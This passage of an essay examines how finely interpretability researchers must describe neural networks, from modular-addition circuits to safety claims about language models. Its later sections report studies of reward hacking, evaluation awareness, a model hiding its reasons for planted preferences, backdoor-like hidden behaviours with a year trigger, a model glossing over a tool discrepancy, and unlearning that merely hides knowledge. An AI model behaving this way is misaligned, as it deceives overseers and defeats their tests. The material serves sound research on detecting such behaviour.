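The hypothesis soon met an apparent counterexample. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add with p = 59 and concluded that they learned two different algorithms. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. In the other, the pizza, the network takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. The cosine of the midpoint's position is

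½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the same holds with sines in place of the cosines of wa, wb and w(a + b)/2. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b, but its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The final scores differ in the same way:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are different, 8 and 10, but a pizza network with only one circle cannot distinguish the pairs. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

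The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each of that network's three main circles, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The researchers could also move networks from one algorithm to the other by changing how much of the attention mechanism they left on. Constant attention favoured the pizza algorithm, and ordinary attention favoured the clock.

If the formulas are right, the same output needs a different explanation under each algorithm. In a clock network, the value of a + b fixes the score of the right answer, so a − b is conditionally irrelevant. In a pizza network with frequency 1, the factor multiplying the cosine is 1 when the inputs are equal and only 0.03 when they are 29 apart. "The inputs add up to 40" could explain why a pizza network answered 40, but it would not explain how high that answer's score was.

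### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

Modular addition defines a group, a set with a rule for combining its members in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another, S₅. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents a and b as matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

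Chughtai and colleagues examined networks for seven groups, with two architectures and four random starts each, and reported finding this algorithm in all of them. But over 50 random starts on S₅, networks differed in which families of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers called these results evidence for *weak* universality, in which networks share general principles, and against *strong* universality, in which they share particular features and circuits. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand networks in general.

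Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found a different algorithm. Suppose the network has to apply one permutation and then another, and a neuron helps to decide whether the combination moves object 1 to position 5. The combination does this exactly when the first permutation sends object 1 to the place that the second sends to position 5. The neuron gives each of the five places a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for one permutation and the opposite number for the other, so the two numbers cancel when the places match. If the neuron fires, the combination cannot move object 1 to position 5, and 25 such facts are enough to identify any permutation.

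In S₅, the group of permutations of five objects, the permutations that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides S₅. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group for six objects. Nearly all the neurons responded to cosets of some kind.

Stander and colleagues then tested the coset account by intervening on the network. Reversing the sign of both permutations' contributions left accuracy at 100%, because matching numbers still cancel, but reversing only one reduced it to 0%. These neurons normally output zero for any negative input, so they also output zero for some mismatches. When the researchers made them output the input's absolute value instead, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The coset account predicts this improvement, and the researchers argue that the matrix account does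 not.

They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The trace tends to be higher when a candidate shares more cosets with the right answer, so a network that counts shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the trace.

This dispute weakens the argument from universality, and training more networks from different random starts would not fix that. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of their algorithm in every network they examined, and Stander and colleagues found coset neurons in every network they trained. A pattern that recurs across hundreds of networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but two different algorithms can both predict it, and choosing between them required interventions inside the networks.

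### Agreement by describing more abstractly

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the number the cosets share.

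This can't work exactly for a prime such as 113, which is divisible only by 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore define *approximate* cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 20 are 12 and 28, so a neuron that responds strongly to 20 also responds to them. Each frequency narrows the answer to such a set, and combining several frequencies leaves one number.

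The experiments covered transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. In most of the settings tested, replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and the trained networks matched this prediction. When p was 66, a composite number, networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets.

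These predictions make the abstract algorithm more informative than "clock or pizza", which only joins two descriptions with "or". But part of the agreement follows from the definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a sine wave satisfies their central theorem about approximate cosets. Finding approximate cosets therefore adds no new information once the neurons are known to follow sine waves.

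*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, finds agreement between networks without moving to a coarser description. The researchers grouped together all the neurons with the same frequency and looked at the shape their inputs trace out over every pair of numbers. In both a clock and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, the shape was a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the clock as Zhong and colleagues defined it is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

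The two studies measured partly different things. Zhong and colleagues relied heavily on the final scores, which depended on a − b much less in their clock network than in their pizza network. Two networks could share the disc in their first hidden layer and still differ in how much of the dependence on a − b remains in the output.

The exception was an MLP that receives the two inputs side by side instead of added together. It learned a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which takes four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and suggest that networks learn either a universal shape or a flattened version of it. This brings the MLP into agreement with the other architectures, again by making the description more general.

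| Description of how the network adds | Networks it fits |
|---|---|
| It uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Nanda and colleagues' main network |
| It begins with a disc | Clock and pizza transformers, and MLPs that add their inputs |
| It begins with a torus or a flattened torus | All of these, and MLPs that keep their inputs apart |
| It intersects approximate cosets | All of these, including versions with up to four layers |
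| It outputs the remainder of a + b | Every network that adds correctly |

Descriptions lower in the table cover more networks but give less information about each one. The last is universal by definition, so universality alone can't make a description good. The lumping objection about red targets and tickles therefore applies to networks too. To justify grouping networks under a broader description, researchers need to show that it still predicts the effects of interventions on each network.

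Even the middle rows may apply to fewer networks than they seem to. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed numbers on circles. In others, the numbers formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. They varied attention strength continuously, while the two later papers tested only its two extremes.

### Why this network, and why networks in general

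The argument from universality conflates explaining why a particular network gave a particular output with explaining why trained networks in general behave as they do.

An example of the first question is why Nanda and colleagues' main network answers 6 to 60 + 59. Other networks add just as well with different frequencies, so a network doesn't need frequency 35 to add, but this one uses it. With equal weights, removing frequency 35 would cut the lead of 6 over 14 from 3.6 to 1.6. Because 6 would still be ahead, the frequency is unnecessary detail in an explanation of why 6 scored higher than 14, but it belongs in an explanation of why its lead was so large. Both conclusions come from changing this network, and comparing it with other networks would not have established them.

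Universality bears on the second question, why trained networks add correctly even for pairs they have never seen. Different networks use different frequencies, but they all succeed. Explaining that success by listing one network's frequencies would be like saying Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet, when she pecks at every shade of red.

However, finding a property in every successful network does not show that it causes their success. Stander and colleagues analysed only networks with perfect test accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues plotted only runs that reached it. To show that the shared algorithm makes the difference, we also need networks that lack it and fail, just as we need to know that Sophie ignores blue.

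Nanda and colleagues provide such a contrast within the training of a single network. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the pairs it saw, did badly on new pairs, and did not use the frequencies it would eventually rely on. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular algorithm, but its error on new pairs stayed high. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only afterwards, as weight decay (a pressure in training towards smaller weights) removed the memorised answers.

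The network had the algorithm for some time before it could generalise, so having the algorithm was not *enough* for success, in Yablo's sense. The proportionate cause seems to be that the network had the algorithm and little memorised material left to interfere with it. Comparing only finished networks would have hidden the second condition.

The reason networks learn circles may lie outside any trained network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the reliable appearance of these features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate during training. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) aims to compute the endpoint of training in advance from the group's multiplication table and the way the group permutes the inputs. If both are right, networks learn circles because of the structure of the task,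 and the random starting weights determine whether a given network uses a particular frequency, such as 35.

### Recurrence in language models

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks on modular addition and check every possible input. They can do neither for a large language model, and they usually don't know in advance which algorithms are possible. The broader evidence on whether networks converge is mixed. McCracken and colleagues cite work reporting that representations in vision and language models become more alike as the models grow, but also studies in which networks diverged even on simple mathematical tasks.

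Addition shows how easily a change of description can make different models look alike. Claude 3.5 Haiku's separate pathways for rough size and last digit look unlike the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in three other models. A coarser description fits all four, since each combines a signal that repeats with one that tracks size. In the helix, these are the position around the axis and the position along it. But this description required no new experiment, and it may not predict how any of the models would respond to a new intervention.

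In subject–verb agreement, the subject's number recurs as a variable across models. Different teams have traced it to an attention head in Pythia-1b, dictionary features in Pythia-70M and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these apparent differences between models may come from the teams' different search methods, which can give different results even for one task in one model.

Comparing Pythia-1b at different points in its training is cleaner, because Yao and colleagues used one method throughout. The model kept predicting the right verbs while the heads that carried the subject's number changed. This is good evidence that a variable can persist when the parts that carry it change, though it comes from one model and one kind of sentence. Makou and colleagues' word-copying circuits likewise support a single mechanism within each of five Pythia models, but they don't show whether the five models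 share one.

The same feature or algorithm can also appear across models because of the tools used to find it. Heap and colleagues extracted readable features from networks with random weights, and Sutter and colleagues extracted a name-tracking algorithm from such networks. If a method finds a feature or an algorithm in networks that have learned nothing, finding it in ten trained models is no evidence that training led them to the same solution.

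A stricter test would transfer the variable from one model to another. A researcher could fit a linear map from Pythia-1b's activations to Llama's on one set of sentences, then use it to patch "plural" from Pythia into Llama on sentences with new nouns and a different structure. If Llama's verbs changed as predicted, and the same procedure failed with an untrained copy of Pythia, the result would show that the two models share a variable in a form that Llama uses. Correcting Llama's agreement errors would still require experiments on Llama to find which of its parts to change.

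## What grain a safety claim needs

An engineer watching an AI agent may want to know whether it is cheating on its current task. A regulator may want to know whether it would ever cheat. Evidence about one run can answer the engineer, but the regulator needs evidence about every input the agent could receive. The right grain for a claim about safety therefore depends on what the claim asserts. Most assert one of these:

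- a harmful concept is active now;
- changing a particular component would change a behaviour;
- a particular factor caused an incident;
- a behaviour will not occur on any input; or
- the model has lost a capability.

### A harmful concept is active now

This claim describes a state of the network without explaining anything, so the evidence for it need not be a cause of that state. A low barometer reading is good evidence of coming rain, even though moving the needle wouldn't change the weather. Likewise, a monitor needs only one reliable indicator of the state, and that indicator can be at any grain.

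Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusals. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they have shown that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Decodability is enough for a warning system. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes trained to detect an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. The probes can run in real time.

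Most such probes need labelled examples. In the second of their posts on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a network's neurons could detect harmful text without them. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem most useful for monitoring when nobody has collected labelled examples yet. Dictionary features are another option, although absorption can make a feature miss cases that its description covers.

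A still coarser indicator is a description in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Training makes

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible on average. The finished pairs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

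This objective does not require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several positions in the text were more often right than isolated ones, and claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specifics, so the descriptions are most trustworthy at a coarse grain.

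Anthropic used these descriptions before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, partly to check for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model represents a test as a test. A model might behave well in a test for that reason alone. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned in writing that it might be in a test.

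Nobody can check these results against the model's true state, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of testing and fell when they steered it away. It also fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations whose prompts they rewrote to be more realistic.

A positive reading is much better evidence than a negative one, because one reliable indicator can show that a concept is active, while showing that it is absent requires checking everywhere it could appear. In a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model had stated in writing, apparently because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. If that passage took up 20 tokens of a 4,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 78% of the time.

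### Changing a component would change a behaviour

Joshi and colleagues mention cases in which a probe detected a concept accurately, but pushing activations along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour. So a claim about control needs evidence from an intervention, and it should describe the change at the grain at which someone will make that change.

Neurons work fairly well for this purpose, since most seem to have one main function. Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering them with vectors from trained methods.

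Researchers can also intervene on a model by editing a verbal description of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions of one activation, converted the old and new texts back into vectors, and added the difference to that activation. Odd answers became much more common, and adding a random vector had less effect. This supports the claim that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice, because the edit included no instruction to choose odd numbers.

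A similar edit was less reliable. The model was completing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit", and when the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, the rhyme changed only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been lost in the conversion from text.

"Changing the planned rhyme changes the line" is therefore too coarse for an engineer who needs the change to work every time. That engineer needs a description fine enough that every way of making the change has nearly the same effect. An engineer who can accept a 50% success rate can use the coarser description, as long as they report the rate.

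### A factor caused an incident

Someone who investigates an incident wants to know what would have prevented it. Joshi and colleagues treat such counterfactual claims as harder to support than claims about average effects, and call them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about changes to recorded activations, because a researcher can make the change and rerun the same prompt. The warning is more convincing for claims about concepts, because researchers may not know which change to the activations would remove one concept without affecting anything else.

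During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian even before "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. In four other transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply (Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish) well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

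This pattern led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These faulty examples are the likely reason the model replied in a foreign language rather than English, while its representation of the user explains why that language was Russian rather than Spanish. Neither explanation requires describing individual neurons. Researchers could test the training-data explanation directly by training a model without the faulty examples.

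Explaining another incident required a finer-grained method. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account because features for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92".

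The graph does not settle whether the model was being deceptive. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That reading seems reasonable, but it depends on when deception appears in the descriptions, which are often wrong about details.

An explanation of a repeated failure can also be too fine-grained. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models (the models that score answers during training). One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide its reason.

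Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the root cause of a model's behaviours. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Their features covered individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the general idea of pleasing reward models. "It prefers chocolate" is too specific, like "scarlet", because it leaves out the other 46 behaviours that the general cause explains.

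A description in ordinary language can still have the wrong grain. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. The pretraining data was the best source in this case, since agents that could search only those documents usually found the invented study almost immediately.

### A behaviour will not occur on any input

Suppose researchers find a direction that represents "this request is harmful", and on 1,000 prompts its value determines whether the model refuses, whatever else they change. This doesn't establish that the model will refuse every harmful request, because a new jailbreak could keep the value low even when the request is harmful. The explanation of refusals would still be true, but the model would comply. A jailbreak could also leave the value high and affect the output by another route, in which case details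 the researchers had treated as irrelevant would matter.

Joshi and colleagues likewise say that patching on tested prompts does not show that a result extends to novel jailbreaks. To extend it, researchers need reason to think that the relevant causal structure stays the same, and test prompts that separate the candidate causes. If every harmful prompt were also rude, for example, the "harmful" direction might track rudeness.

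Even a large number of random tests can miss rare failures. If a behaviour never occurs in n independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million requests. This bound also assumes that future requests resemble the tests, which is not true of requests from people looking for failures.

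Looking inside a model can reveal behaviours that no test prompt triggers. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron, and gave the results to an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5. The auditor examined 58 models with hidden behaviours three times each. It identified 40% of the behaviours from outputs alone, 61% when it could also steer the models along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had the neuron readings as well. These figures come from a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

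One model discussed Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Finding one such behaviour refutes the claim that a model has none, but a failed search supports the claim only weakly, because even the best-equipped auditor missed a quarter of the behaviours that researchers had planted.

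A claim about every input needs a description that covers every route to the behaviour, but the description need not be fine-grained. If a developer's program blocks a particular word just before the model outputs it, the word will never appear, whatever happens in the neurons, because every route to the word passes through the program. Deception has no mark in the output as simple as a particular word, so ruling it out would require either another point that every route passes through or an account of all the routes inside the network.

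### What a guarantee costs

Researchers have proved guarantees for small networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks copy whatever they attend to, and they attend to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number just below it.

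The researchers turned this explanation into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value b. Unlike an ordinary ablation, a proof must cover the case where the unexplained parts of the network take the values that lower accuracy most, so it tests whether the omitted detail could ever matter, not just whether it usually does.

There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column is (1 − b) × 16.8 million.

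| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences on which the network may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | About 13,000 |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst about their order | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | About 790,000 |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most of those checks | 2²¹ | 70.2% | About 5 million |

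Using the network's structure cut the compute needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and weakened the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Relying further on the explanation cut the compute by another factor of 16 but weakened the guarantee considerably, because the explanation did not match the network exactly.

Even the tightest of these bounds falls short of "never". With N equally likely inputs, a guarantee excludes every failure only if

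b > 1 − 1/N

Here that means an accuracy above 99.99999%. Checking every input to a language model is also impossible, even for short prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts.

Gross and colleagues found that unexplained remainders can compound from one component to the next. Suppose each of Pythia-1b's 16 layers had an unexplained part that could move the verb preference by 0.5 in either direction. If these effects were independent, they would typically add up to about 2, less than the model's average preference of 3.48. But a proof would have to allow for the worst case, a total of 8, which could reverse the preference. An explanation can therefore be accurate enough for nearly every sentence and still not guarantee which verb the model will prefer.

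Later researchers extended compact proofs to modular addition and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better bounds in that work, but people had to write the proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates another kind of guarantee. Its algorithms find circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. A researcher could then study the smaller circuit instead of the full model, but only for inputs in that region, and would still have to prove that the circuit is safe.

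### A capability has been removed

Developers use unlearning, a kind of further training, to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They usually test the result by checking whether the model now fails questions on the subject. This test does not distinguish a model that no longer has the knowledge from one that still has it but is prevented from using it in its answers.

Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide it. According to 凤凰网, some of the models scored close to 25% on 1,987 questions with four options each, about what guessing would give. That test asks the model for the letter of an answer. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the written answers, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right one first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before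 unlearning.

The methods hid the knowledge in different ways. With some, cybersecurity text acts like a backdoor trigger and disrupts the model's computation. Their low scores make these methods look the most successful. With four others, the model seems to reach the answer partway through its layers and suppress it near the output. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers rank first again. For two further methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

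One coarse intervention can therefore refute a claim that knowledge has been removed, but supporting the claim requires much finer knowledge of the network, because the same fact can survive in several places. For 15 of the 18 facts that Shone and Dunlap tested, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. Deleting whole neurons can also remove too much, because one neuron may contribute to both hazardous and harmless answers, as the one that adds "John" does.

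The claim should also cover modest retraining, since anyone who has the model's weights can train it further. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed. Accuracy on other such facts, which nobody could infer from the retraining set, returned to 88% of its original level. A developer has to state how much retraining the claim allows for, because with enough of it any capable model could relearn the subject from scratch.

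### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now also studies models at several levels of abstraction. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

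Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these incidents. These needs mostly concern what is active in a model now and what caused a particular event. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, coarse descriptions were often enough to answer such questions, and finer tools were available as a check.

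The case for continuing full decomposition is strongest for claims about untested inputs and lost capabilities. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. A good monitor is enough for many practical goals, but predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs requires knowing which routes exist, including those no incident has yet revealed.

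Cammarata, writing before Lindsey's announcement, argues that decomposition is also more feasible than researchers had thought. If a network's own neurons and circuits are readable, AI agents can study them directly and on a large scale. Tigges and colleagues found some support for this: neurons have most of their influence when they fire strongly, which is also when descriptions of them are most precise. But those descriptions still leave out part of what the neurons do, and a guarantee would have to allow for the worst effects of the omitted part.

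The change of priorities therefore seems sensible for a team that has to investigate incidents now, but succeeding at that work would not justify claiming that a model will never misbehave. Fully decomposing a model might eventually justify that claim, but nobody has come close to doing this for a large language model.

The following table gives the grain each claim needs and a result that would refute it.

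| Claim | Explanandum | Grain needed | Check that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful concept is active now | None, since the claim reports a state on one input | Any indicator that tracks the concept and not just what usually accompanies it | Remove the concept from the input but keep its usual companions, and the indicator still fires |
| Changing a component would change a behaviour | The difference the change makes on stated inputs | The component someone will change, described finely enough that different ways of changing it have similar effects | Make the change, and the behaviour shifts no more than after a random change of the same size |
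| A factor caused an incident | Why this event happened rather than a stated alternative | The coarsest factor that accounts for the contrast, with enough of the mechanism to trace its source | Rerun the case without the factor and with backups disabled, and the incident still happens |
| A behaviour will not occur on any input | Its absence across every possible input | Any grain that covers every route, with a worst-case limit on whatever it leaves out | Find one input that produces the behaviour |
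| A capability has been removed | Failure on every test of the capability, including after a stated amount of retraining | Fine enough to identify everything that carried the capability, including backups | Restore a few neurons, remove one direction or retrain briefly on related facts, and the capability returns |
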